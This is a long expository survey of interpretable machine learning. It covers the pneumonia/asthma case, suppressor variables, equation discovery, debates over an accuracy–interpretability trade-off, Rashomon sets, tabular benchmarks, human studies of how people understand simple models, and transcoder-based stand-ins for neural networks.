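The best-known argument for models that people can read comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions, but a rule-based model fitted to the same data contained the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home without that care. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and they had no way of knowing what else it had learned.

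Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) with an additive model that also allowed some interactions between pairs of inputs. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) lists a pneumonia dataset of this kind with 46 inputs and 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. The additive model again linked asthma to low risk, but this time anyone who looked at the asthma term could see the link. Because the model adds up its terms, a doctor can delete or correct that one without changing the others.

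The case supports simple models, but the model supplied only part of the explanation. It correctly showed that asthma was associated with survival among these patients. Doctors noticed that something was wrong because they already knew that asthma is dangerous, and they found the reason in how hospitals treat such patients, which the model did not include. They would probably have missed a misleading pattern that looked plausible.

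### A large weight on an irrelevant input

Doctors could at least take the asthma term as a correct report of who survived. Sometimes even that is a mistake. Suppose someone weighs flour in a bowl. Let s be the weight of the flour and d the weight of the bowl. The first input is the weight of both together, and the second is the weight of the empty bowl:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The best prediction of the amount of flour, s, is x₁ − x₂, the total weight minus the weight of the bowl, and it is always exactly right. The two coefficients, 1 and −1, are equal in size. But if cooks choose their bowls at random, the weight of the bowl is unrelated to the amount of flour. A reader who took the coefficient of −1 to mean that heavy bowls go with less flour would be wrong.

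An input like x₂, which improves predictions without being related to the outcome, is called a suppressor variable. In this example, it lets the model subtract the bowl from x₁. Without x₂, and if s and d vary equally, the best linear model predicts that the flour differs from its average by half as much as x₁ differs from its own, which leaves half of the variance in s unexplained. The size of a weight also doesn't show how strongly an input is related to the outcome. If someone records the bowl in kilograms and everything else in grams, the model's weight for x₂ becomes −1,000.

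*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example with the sign of x₂ reversed, and describes a medical version. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises from 120 at age 30 to 140 at age 70. A reading of 140 is then 20 points too high for a 30-year-old but normal for a 70-year-old. A good linear model corrects for this by giving age a negative weight. Someone who read the model as a list of risk factors would conclude that old age protects against the disease.

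Studying the equation more carefully will not prevent the mistake. Suppose x₁ is a household's monthly income, x₂ is its spending, and the two vary independently. The best prediction of the household's savings is again x₁ − x₂, but here high spending does go with low savings. Both cases have the same simple equation, so a reader can tell them apart only by knowing how the data arose. The bowl adds to the reading on the scale, whereas spending reduces what is left to save. Haufe and colleagues point out that the usual way of reading linear and additive models assumes that the inputs are independent, which they often are not.

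It is unclear even whether the model "uses" x₂. Typing in a false weight for the bowl changes the prediction, but moving the flour to a heavier bowl raises both inputs and leaves the prediction the same. This ambiguity matters when an auditor finds a weight on sex in a hiring model. The model may be using sex as evidence of how well people will work, or it may be removing differences between men and women that distort another input, such as a test score, which would make its predictions depend less on sex.

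Haufe and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to relate a fitted linear model's output to each input separately. In the flour example, x₁ rises and falls with the output and x₂ does not, so this check identifies the bowl as a suppressor. The check would not have caught the asthma problem, because asthma really was associated with survival. It also cannot tell a cause from an effect. If a disease produces a symptom, treating the symptom may change a model's prediction without changing the disease. *FlagGAM* (2026), which introduces an additive model built from simple rules, warns users not to treat the model's rules as causal or diagnostic thresholds unless experts in the field have checked them.

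Simplicity still helps here, as Haufe and colleagues acknowledge, because a sparse model leaves fewer inputs to investigate. Someone can check the causal role of five inputs one by one, which is not feasible with 5,000. But the investigation requires knowledge from outside the model.

### Short equations without a known mechanism

Some scientists hope to find laws of nature by fitting equations to measurements. Equation discovery methods start from a library of possible terms, such as a quantity, its square and its rate of change in space, and search for an equation that fits the data using as few terms as possible. A well-known example from 2016 is SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics). Researchers often call the resulting equations interpretable because they are short.

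Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, argue that research on equation discovery and related methods confuses sparsity with interpretability. They classified 16 papers by how each used the term "interpretability". All 16 relied on sparsity. Eight also required that a reader be able to predict the equation's behavior over a wide range of inputs, and only two considered whether its terms had a known physical meaning.

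One of their thought experiments concerns a beam fixed at one end. A method finds that a force F at the free end moves it by

u = λ₁F − λ₂F²

where λ₁ and λ₂ are positive. An engineer will recognize the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as stiffening when the beam bends a lot. The engineer will also distrust the equation above F = λ₁/(2λ₂), where it implies that pushing harder bends the beam less. But all of this comes from what engineers already know about beams. If F is instead the number of hours a student spends revising and u is the student's test result compared with the average, the equation is just as short, and nobody can say what the second term stands for or whether the predicted decline is real.

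In another of Rowan and Doostan's examples, a method recovers an equation for the concentration of a substance in a fluid. Three of its terms describe the substance being carried by the flow, spreading out, and reacting. The fourth term, also short, multiplies the concentration by how steeply it changes in space. The equation may predict new data well, but no known process corresponds to this term. Rowan and Doostan compare this with Kepler's laws of planetary motion, complete by 1619, which were short and accurate although Kepler did not know why they held. Newton derived them from his mechanics and the law of gravity about 70 years later.

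Rowan and Doostan propose to call a fitted model in physics interpretable only if it can be derived from basic physical principles or fills a known gap in a model derived that way. A sufficiently new discovery would therefore not be interpretable at first. They still see a use for sparsity, because a short equation is more likely than a neural network to be derived later, as Kepler's laws were.

Their criticism is sound if the target is the world, but they accept an odd consequence of their definition, which is that a large neural network would be interpretable if it gave the energy stored in a stretched material, because physicists know what that energy is and how it enters the other equations. Physicists can use this knowledge to understand what the network's output means, but not to explain why the network gives a higher value for one stretch than for another. Räz's account covers this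 kind of question, and a short formula can answer it.

### The case against a necessary trade-off

A model that people can read easily is of little use if its predictions are poor. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her claim is about data whose inputs already mean something, such as age or number of previous arrests. When those inputs are well prepared, she argues, there is often no significant difference in accuracy between complex models and much simpler ones.

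Cynthia Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using data that included free-text repair tickets and cable records from as far back as the 1890s. On any fixed version of the dataset, the accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team improved accuracy much more by reading its models, finding mistakes in the data and in its own assumptions, and fitting again. The most accurate models it found were sparse. In a 2018 contest, the credit-scoring company FICO told entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it, but an additive model did just as well and won a prize.

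Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

- Predict an arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
- Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person has more than three previous offences, and no arrest for everyone else.

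On data from Broward County, Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that uses more than 130 factors. Using so many factors also leaves room for clerical errors. If 1% of entries are wrong, 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least one mistake.

But COMPAS is weaker evidence than the other cases. Rudin herself says that experts designed it by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that a short public rule can be as accurate as a long secret one, which matters for courts but is little evidence about neural networks. It may also be impossible to predict arrests very well from such records, in which case a complex model could not be much more accurate than a simple one.

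Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, cite an early comparison by the statistician David Hand, in which simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. They advise starting with a linear model or a tree, then moving on to additive models, and accepting more complexity only if it improves predictions enough to matter.

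An accurate simple model can be hard to find even where one exists. The algorithm behind the three rules looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is hard in general, like the problems in the previous section, although the algorithm did it for the Florida data in under a minute. Older methods add one condition at a time and never reconsider the whole model. According to Rudin, they may use 200 conditions where five would do, and people then blame the type of model when the search was at fault. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets and found that those that explicitly look for sparse models took much longer to train.

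### Many models that fit equally well

Searching for a simple model that is also accurate can take a lot of computation, so it helps to know beforehand whether the search is likely to succeed. Rudin presented a quick way to check in a 2019 talk, *Do Simpler Models Exist and How Can We Find Them?* Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) develop the idea in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*. They call the set of models that are almost as accurate as the best one the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. They argue that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model.

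Suppose a family contains a billion models, of which a million are simple, and one model in 10,000 is almost as accurate as the best. If simple models are as likely as the others to be accurate, about 100 simple models will be almost as accurate as the best. But that condition can easily fail. If the outcome depends on an intricate combination of inputs, there may be thousands of accurate models, none of them simple. Semenova and colleagues present the existence of large sets of near-best models (Rashomon sets) in practice as a hypothesis. They suggest testing for one by fitting several very different types of model and, if they all perform about equally well, looking for a simple one.

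Rudin expects large sets because finite data leave a lot undecided. For the same reason, there may be several simple models that each account for the data differently. Suppose every flat in a dataset has exactly one room for each 25 square metres. One model predicts a rent of 12 euros per square metre, another predicts 300 euros per room, and a third predicts 6 euros per square metre plus 150 per room. All three predict the same rent for every flat in the data. But if a landlord puts up a wall that turns two rooms into three, the first model predicts no change in rent, the second an increase of 300 euros, and the third an increase of 150.

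The problem also occurs in practice, though real inputs rarely match so exactly. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes additive models of demand for rental bikes that have similar accuracy but visibly different curves. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* also found that different algorithms for fitting additive models led to different insights.

Rudin thinks this variety could be useful, because experts can choose the version that makes most sense to them. That is reasonable for a bank that wants to explain its own decisions, since it only has to explain the model it adopts. But if an expert wants to know why rents differ, picking the most sensible-looking of several equally accurate models is risky, because it may only confirm what they already believed. Levins's rule of trusting only what different models have in common would be safer here, although the three rent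 models have very little in common except that larger flats, which also have more rooms, cost more.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests on tables of data suggest that the simplest models are usually less accurate. *TabArena* (2025) compares models on 51 datasets and rates them with the Elo system from chess. A lead of 400 points means the higher-rated model should win 91% of its comparisons with the other, and a random forest with default settings is fixed at 1,000 points (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). The best linear model has 919 points, and a tuned neural network called RealMLP has 1,569. RealMLP should therefore beat the best linear model on about 98% of datasets.

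A method can win often but by small margins, so *TabArena* also measures how much lower the best method's error is on each dataset. On average, it is 31% lower than the best linear entry's error and 6% lower than RealMLP's. A 31% reduction could take the error from 2.9% to 2%, which many users would not notice, or from 29% to 20%, which they would. Rudin's statement that differences are often insignificant is therefore compatible with some of these results, but it fits an average less well than it fits her selected cases.

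The leading models have improved since then. *TabAbax* (2026) ranks 99 methods on the 51 datasets. Kumo-Tabular, one of a new group of neural networks that developers train in advance to work on many different tables, is near the top with 1,957 points. In another *TabAbax* ranking, the best linear entry has 949 points, still a little below the default random forest.

Accuracy can depend heavily on which kind of simple model is chosen, and this is lost in averages. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven datasets using a score with a maximum of 1. On one dataset, XGBoost, a popular method that adds up the predictions of many small trees, scored 0.974. A single decision tree scored 0.932, while logistic regression, the usual linear model for predicting categories, scored 0.358. On another dataset, XGBoost scored 0.716, logistic regression 0.701 and the tree 0.645. On a third, both simple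 models fell far behind XGBoost's 0.638, with the tree scoring 0.448 and logistic regression 0.224.

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, provides a more gradual comparison. These are some of the results, with the better of two complex models, XGBoost and a neural network, in the last row:

| Model | House prices (error) | Bike rentals (error) | Diabetes (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.728 | 141.9 | 0.825 |
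| Additive | 0.550 | 99.8 | 0.829 |
| Additive with pairs of inputs | 0.462 | 49.4 | 0.831 |
| Better of two complex models | 0.469 | 40.6 | 0.824 |

The diabetes score is the chance that a model ranks a random person with diabetes above a random person without it. The more complex models scored no higher on this dataset. On house prices, the linear model did much worse than the others, but an additive model with terms for pairs of inputs did as well as the complex ones. In the bike rental data, demand at eight in the morning is likely to be high on a working day and low on a Sunday. A purely additive model can't express that, because it only adds one curve for the hour to another for the day. Allowing pairs of inputs halved the error.

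Including pairs of variables also makes the model harder to read. Koike says the fitted surfaces are often so irregular that nobody can compare them with what experts know, and proposes an additive model in which every pair contributes a single smooth hill or valley. A version for survival on the *Titanic* has three such shapes. One raises the predicted chances of women in first class, one lowers those of adults in third class, and one raises those of women without a spouse or siblings on board. On bike rentals, a version with 15 shapes had an error of 66.0, compared with 99.8 for the ordinary additive model and 49.4 for the model with irregular surfaces. On diabetes, the smooth version lost almost no accuracy.

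A single tree also did well on bike rentals, with an error of 58.6. But Koike used default settings, which usually place no limit on a tree's size, so this one may have thousands of leaves. Its low error is poor evidence that simple models can be accurate, unless a much smaller tree could match it.

### When conditions change

*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) describes the *TabArena* datasets as IID (independent and identically distributed), meaning that the test cases come from the same conditions as the cases used for fitting. In practice, a hospital may use a model fitted to another hospital's patients. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear model can be the more accurate choice when conditions differ in this way.

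Suppose a flexible model and a linear model are fitted to data from one hospital and then used in a second. The outcome is the sum of a linear part, which is the same in both hospitals, and a nonlinear part, which may differ. The flexible model has learned both parts perfectly from the first hospital, and the linear model has learned only the linear part. If the nonlinear part has the same shape in the second hospital but is only 30% as strong, the flexible model still adds all of it, so its error is 70% of the nonlinear part's size in the first hospital. The linear model leaves that part out, so its error is 30% of that size. The squared errors are in the ratio 0.49 to 0.09. If the nonlinear part keeps 70% of its strength, the ratio is reversed, and at 50% the two models are equally accurate.

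Lin and colleagues stress that this result is conditional. A flexible model does better if the complicated pattern is stable, and a linear model has no protection if the linear part changes. The asthma pattern is an example of the second problem. Asthma is a yes-or-no input, so a linear model can represent its effect with one weight, which would be badly wrong in a hospital that did not send asthma patients to intensive care.

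### Images, text and medicine

The accuracy gap between simple and complex models is widest for raw images and text, where a single pixel or word means very little by itself. If a cat moves slightly to the left in a photograph, almost every pixel around it changes, so no fixed weight for a pixel can indicate a cat. A linear model with one weight per word gives "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" the same score because they contain the same words. Someone could add inputs that describe shapes or phrases, but would then need a complex model to compute them.

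Rudin agrees that sparsity makes no sense for pixels and suggests a different kind of interpretability for images. She and her colleagues add to a neural network a layer that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow, the network adds up how closely the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble stored examples. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the original networks. A person can follow this addition, but ordinary layers of a deep network still compute the resemblances. This is evidence that a complex model can have a readable part, but not that a simple model can replace it.

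In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) distinguishes two kinds of interpretability by design in medicine. "Strong" interpretability means using a simple model, such as a regression or a tree, while "moderate" interpretability means building readable components into a deep network. Grote thinks a regression or a tree is unlikely to match a deep network on clinical tasks where the network performs outstandingly well. He also points out that the argument against a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is empirical. Rudin has not found a high-stakes problem that requires an opaque model, but a new kind of network could produce such a case at any time.

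Grote prefers a model whose workings doctors know reasonably well and whose performance is stable, even if it scores somewhat lower in tests. He presents this as a judgement about which risks to accept. Good test results can be misleading. Several networks that appeared to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays were relying on text markers or the position of the patient's shoulders. Another diagnosed eye disease better than specialists during development, but could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

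Grote's main example is a moderately interpretable network for judging whether a lump in a mammogram is malignant. Radiologists marked the edges of lumps in some of the training images, and the network compares new images with these examples. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1, the radiologists scored 0.91 and the network about 0.84. Grote considers this close, but he notes that it was unclear how well an unconstrained deep network would have done, so it was unknown how much accuracy, if any, was lost by making this one readable.

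## Experiments on how well people understand simple models

Someone who can read every weight in a model may still misunderstand it, so researchers have to test people to find out which models they understand. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) distinguishes two properties that such experiments can measure. A model is more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. The rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days is easy to apply, but nobody would believe it.

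### Flat prices in New York

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They preregistered their hypotheses, which means that they put them on record before collecting the data. Participants estimated what flats on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for, with a linear model to help them. One version of the model used two inputs:

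price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version kept these numbers and added weights for six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions, which made four groups, one for each combination of two or eight inputs and visible or hidden weights. Everyone saw all eight facts about each flat. With one exception, the researchers used flats for which both versions gave the same prediction to the nearest $100,000, so differences between the groups had to come from how the model looked.

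The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a fifth group with no model. After ten practice flats, participants saw twelve new ones. For each new flat, people with a model guessed its prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. The paper's test statistics imply that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations (the usual spread between participants in the same group) lower than in the other groups, which is a large effect. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave almost the same result. But showing the weights helped only when there were few of them. People who saw all eight weights of the larger model made the worst guesses, worse even than people who used the same model with its weights hidden. Both the two-input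 and eight-input models are linear, so being linear was not enough to make a model easy to work out in one's head.

People with the visible two-input model strayed from its predictions about as far as people with the hidden eight-input model strayed from theirs. The gap was about 0.06 standard deviations in both experiments, too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers planned the first experiment to detect a gap of $50,000, so they could have missed a much smaller one. On ordinary flats, people should have followed the visible model more closely, because it was more accurate than they were. In the first experiment, people reported more confidence in the visible two-input model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, even though they did not follow it more closely.

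### Catching the model's mistakes

The last two flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One of them, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-input model adds $1,050,000 for the three bathrooms and predicts a price of $1,516,000. It would predict $816,000 for the same flat with one bathroom. Anyone who noticed that the flat was odd should have estimated a price well below the model's prediction.

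People who could see the weights corrected the prediction less than people who could not. Judging from the test statistics, the difference was about $37,000, or 0.2 standard deviations, in the first experiment and 0.34 standard deviations in the second. These effects are fairly small, but most people would expect a transparent model to do the opposite. For the other odd flat, which had two bathrooms, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people moved from the prediction. People with no model estimated that flat's price more accurately than people who had one.

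The mistake came from the weight of $350,000 per bathroom. The researchers had found this by reading the weights, and they invented the three-bathroom flat to exploit it. The model's simple form therefore let them work out where it would fail, but seeing the same equation did not help participants find the problem.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve flats before they heard about the model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the first estimate and the prediction each person closed. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has closed half the gap. People moved about as far towards the visible two-input model's predictions as towards the hidden eight-input model's. This time, people who saw the weights corrected the odd predictions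 as well as everyone else did.

One possible reason is that making an estimate first drew people's attention to the flat itself. Another is that participants in the earlier experiments could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they gave their own price. Someone who had correctly worked out $1.5 million may have stayed close to that number.

The fourth experiment had 800 participants and used only the two-input model. The researchers removed the guessing step, so the participants' guesses were no longer on the screen. They showed half of the participants a red message saying that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The unusual flats were the one with 726 square feet and another with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Without the message, people who saw the weights corrected the model less, as before, by about 0.35 standard deviations for each flat.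 With the message, the difference disappeared for the larger flat and fell to about 0.16 standard deviations for the smaller one, which was no longer significant.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the likely cause is information overload, meaning that people who are busy with a model's numbers fail to notice that the flat is strange. The experiment is good evidence that the guess on the screen was not the whole cause, but weaker evidence for overload. The change for the smaller flat could be due to chance, and the formula has only three numbers, which is not much information. The visible weights may instead have given people a reason to accept a high price, since three bathrooms at $350,000 each come to over a million. The message also included a request to take the unusual layout into account, which would have weakened that reason too.

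### Larger and smaller models

Huysmans and colleagues (2011) were among the first to test whether people understand smaller models better. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that people in that study answered questions about larger models less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence, although the link with size was weaker in parts of the study. Piltaver and colleagues (2016) later found a clear relationship between the size of a decision tree and how hard it was to understand.

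Layout matters as well as size. Huysmans and colleagues also compared trees and rules with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions next to their outcomes. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) reports that people understood the tables significantly better. A table often repeats conditions that a tree states once, so the format that is easiest to understand may not be the shortest.

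Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students to compare pairs of models. The students found smaller models more understandable for a dataset about contact lenses, but preferred larger models for one about employment contracts, which the researchers expected them to know more about. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that the extra steps and inputs may have made decisions on a familiar subject easier to follow. The study collected only opinions, so it doesn't show whether the students would have made fewer mistakes with the larger models.

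Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, found that people made fewer mistakes with the larger of two models. They gave 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning five questions about a decision tree with 31 nodes and five matching questions about a much shorter list of rules. Both models approximated a random forest that predicted the risk of diabetes. The students answered more accurately about the tree (p = 0.02). When asked to work out which part of the model mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly for the tree, compared with 65% for the list.

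The likely reason is that readers of a list have to check that no earlier rule applies before they use a later one, while readers of a tree can follow one path and ignore the rest. This agrees with the proofs that some questions are harder to answer about rule lists than about trees. In a second task, about a program that balances a pole on a moving cart, students did at least as well with a 15-node tree as with a smaller set of rules, but the difference was not significant. Bastani and colleagues were testing trees from their own algorithm, and they varied form and size together. Their result shows only that size is a poor guide when the two models have different forms, not that larger trees are easier to understand than smaller ones.

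### Readable models against hidden ones

Many researchers assume that people understand linear models and decision trees better than models whose workings are hidden. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested this in two studies with people who knew something about the topic of the predictions. In one, 168 people who worked in schools used models that predicted whether a student would fail. In the other, 168 people who worked in real estate used models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000.

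In two studies, each participant saw one readable model, either a linear model or a decision tree, and one random forest with its workings hidden. Some of the hidden models came with a chart of Shapley values, which showed how much each input had contributed to the prediction. For each model, participants predicted the output for one case and named the most important input. Neither study found a significant difference between readable and hidden models on either task. Participants rated the readable models as more confusing than the hidden ones.

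Bell and colleagues conclude that hidden models may be as explainable as readable ones, which is a stronger claim than the data support. Every participant saw a ranking of the inputs by overall importance, which already contains the answer to one of the two questions. Each study also had only about 160 answers per task for each category of model, so the margin of error on a difference is roughly ten percentage points either way, and the studies could have missed a moderate advantage for either category. Bell and colleagues also say that users of a hidden model can understand what it does without understanding how it works.

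In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) instead asked 796 people on Mechanical Turk to compare pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices and judge which would be more accurate in practice. The researchers had fitted one model to listings from New York and the other to listings from Los Angeles, then tested both on New York. The New York model was always the right answer.

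Participants saw a bar chart of each model's most important inputs, with between 1 and 19 bars. Some charts showed the weights of linear models and others showed Shapley values. A control group saw bars of random length, which contained no information about the model at all. These were the results for the control group, for Shapley values and for ridge regression, a type of linear model:

| Chart | 19 numerical inputs | 8 further inputs added | Overall |
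|---|---|---|---|
| Random bars | 49.5% correct | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Shapley values | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

With 19 numerical inputs, people did best with ridge regression, though not by much. When the researchers added eight more inputs, most of them yes-or-no categories, people did worse with ridge regression than with random bars. The number of bars in the chart had no detectable effect. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people who had no better basis for choosing picked the model with the lower displayed error, which would have been right for six of the ten listings in the version with extra inputs. Without the random bars for comparison, someone could easily have taken 60% as a sign that the charts were helping.

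In the New York experiment, people could predict the output of a small model whose workings they could see more easily than that of a large one. The Airbnb results suggest that showing people fewer inputs doesn't help them much to judge whether a model is good.

### Feeling that one understands

Xuan and colleagues tested 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw either a decision tree or a logistic regression that predicted the risk of a disease from measurements such as blood glucose. They also saw three partial explanations: a bar chart of each input's importance, a map of how the prediction changed with two of the inputs, and the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. For each explanation, they judged whether two statements were true, false or impossible to infer.

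One of the two statements was about information in the explanation. People judged it correctly 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the smallest change and only 50% with the full model, even though that model was simple. Guessing would give about 33%.

The other statement went beyond the explanation, so the right answer was "cannot infer". For example, a bar chart may show that body mass index is important to a model without showing whether a higher index raises or lowers the predicted risk. People did much worse on these statements, with a best result of 39%, for the smallest change. People who saw the tree were significantly more likely to go beyond the information than people who saw the regression, although both groups understood the stated information about equally well. This may be because a tree looks so easy to read that people don't consider what it leaves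 out.

In both this experiment and that of Bell and colleagues, many people wrongly assumed that the question at the top of a tree must involve its most important input. Suppose the top question removes 30 errors, and another input appears in three later questions that remove 15 errors each. That input removes 45 errors in total, so it matters more, even though a reader has to search the tree to find it.

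Xuan and colleagues also asked people how confident they were. On statements about information in the explanation, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. But on statements that went beyond the explanation, people who wrongly thought they could infer the answer were more confident than people who realized they could not. This difference was significant for the bar chart and for the full model.

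This makes a feeling of understanding a poor measure of actual understanding, because people who do not notice that information is missing have no reason to doubt themselves. In a related effect, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, people think they know how a zip works until somebody asks them to explain it. People can also underestimate their understanding. Participants in Bell and colleagues' study found readable models more confusing but did not do significantly worse with them. A company that asks users whether an explanation is clear will therefore learn whether they like it, but to measure understanding it needs test questions, including some that the explanation does not answer.

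### Short and long explanations

People often favour simple explanations even when a more complex one is more likely. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo (2007) asked people to explain symptoms that could come from one disease or from two other diseases together. They tended to prefer the single disease and needed disproportionately strong evidence before they chose the pair. If, for example, the single disease affects one person in 200 and each of the other two independently affects one in ten, the pair occurs in one person in 100, so it is twice as likely as the single disease. In the experiments, people gave up this preference when the probabilities clearly supported the more complex explanation.

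Later work found the opposite preference in everyday settings. Zemla and colleagues (2017) collected explanations from online sources, including a forum where people ask for things to be explained as if to a five-year-old. Participants gave higher ratings to explanations with more causes. Zemla and colleagues suggest that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable.

Experts may also want more detail. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Kononenko in which doctors rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. They preferred a model that gave a weight to every fact about the patient and sorted the facts into those for and against the diagnosis.

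Fürnkranz and colleagues showed 258 people pairs of rules, one shorter and one longer, and collected 1,002 judgements of which rule in each pair was more plausible. The two rules usually covered a similar number of cases. In one pair, one rule identified edible mushrooms by smell alone, and the other used the gills, stalk, ring and spore colour. People preferred longer rules about mushrooms and about the quality of life in cities. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between length and plausibility was 0.37 for mushrooms and 0.20 for cities. Length made no significant difference for rules about films and traffic accidents.

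Some of this preference may come from misreading "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes people who are either, but a rule for mushrooms with broad gills and a smooth stalk covers only those with both. The researchers repeated the test with people who had to pass questions about the logical meaning of "and". The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, at 0.28.

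Extra detail can mislead people about probability. When Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda to participants, 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Preferring a longer rule is not always the same mistake, because an extra condition can make a rule right more often in the cases it covers.

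But people may trust a longer rule too much when few cases support it. Fürnkranz and colleagues showed people how often each rule about films had been right. One rule had been right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%, and a longer one for 29 of 55, or 53%. Across such pairs, people tended to prefer the rule with the higher percentage and paid no detectable attention to the number of films. A percentage based on 995 films is much more reliable than one based on 55, so people were ignoring one of the main advantages of short, general rules.

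*Simplicity isn't as simple as you think*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that simpler explanations also need not match the reasons people give for their own labels. Its measure treats an explanation as simplest if it attributes a prediction entirely to one input. An explanation that attributes a film review's negative label to the single word "slow" would get the best possible score, even if most readers would point to a whole paragraph. A simple explanation also doesn't show that a case was easy, because the paper found simple explanations for cases that people found complex to label.

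### Who took part, and in what

Most participants in these experiments were lay people who spent a few minutes on models with a handful of inputs. Sessions averaged about 13 minutes in the study by Xuan and colleagues and nine or ten in the study by Bell and colleagues. A nurse who has used the same five-line score for years may understand it much better than these participants understood their models. Background seems to matter too, since people with more education did better on both kinds of statement in the study by Xuan and colleagues. None of these experiments provides direct evidence about long lists of rules or linear models with thousands of inputs.

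The choice of cases can matter more than the choice of model. Dinu and colleagues estimated that some Airbnb listings were much harder to judge than others, and that this variation was larger than almost every other effect they measured. This is a reason to be cautious about the finding that visible weights make a model's mistakes harder to notice. That finding rests on one flat in each of the first two New York experiments and two flats in the fourth, and every mistake came from the same weight for bathrooms. The result might be different for a model that went wrong in some other way.

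Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also point out that they did not study whether people are more willing to adopt a simple model. Participants with any of the four models estimated the prices of ordinary flats more accurately than participants with none, so if people are more willing to adopt a simple model, it could improve their decisions even if they understood it no better.

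## Simplified stand-ins for neural networks, tested against the originals

Someone can understand a simplified stand-in for a neural network perfectly and still be wrong about the network itself. Researchers can check for this by running both on the same inputs, comparing their outputs, and making changes inside each.

### Replace, compare, interpret

Researchers usually replace a network, or part of one, with something simpler, then run both versions on test inputs and measure how often the outputs agree. If agreement is high, they study the simpler version and treat what they find as true of the original.

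While LIME replaces the whole network near one input, a transcoder replaces one feedforward step of a transformer and leaves the rest of the network running. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a transcoder as having more units than the step it replaces, but with few active at once. It is therefore simpler only in that a reader has fewer active units to examine for any one input. *Circuit Tracing*, from the AI company Anthropic, puts components of this kind into an 18-layer language model and traces the steps of a computation in the resulting "replacement model".

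Each replaced part passes its errors on to the next, so a good fit for every part doesn't guarantee a good fit for the whole. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to an image generator, replacing 32 feedforward steps with transcoders of 49,152 units each, of which between 23 and 605 are active on average. It checks both kinds of fit by measuring each transcoder's error separately, then generating whole images with all 32 in place. The separate errors ranged from about 0.1% to 1% for transcoders that process text and from 4% to 30% for those that process the image, a gap that a single average would have hidden.

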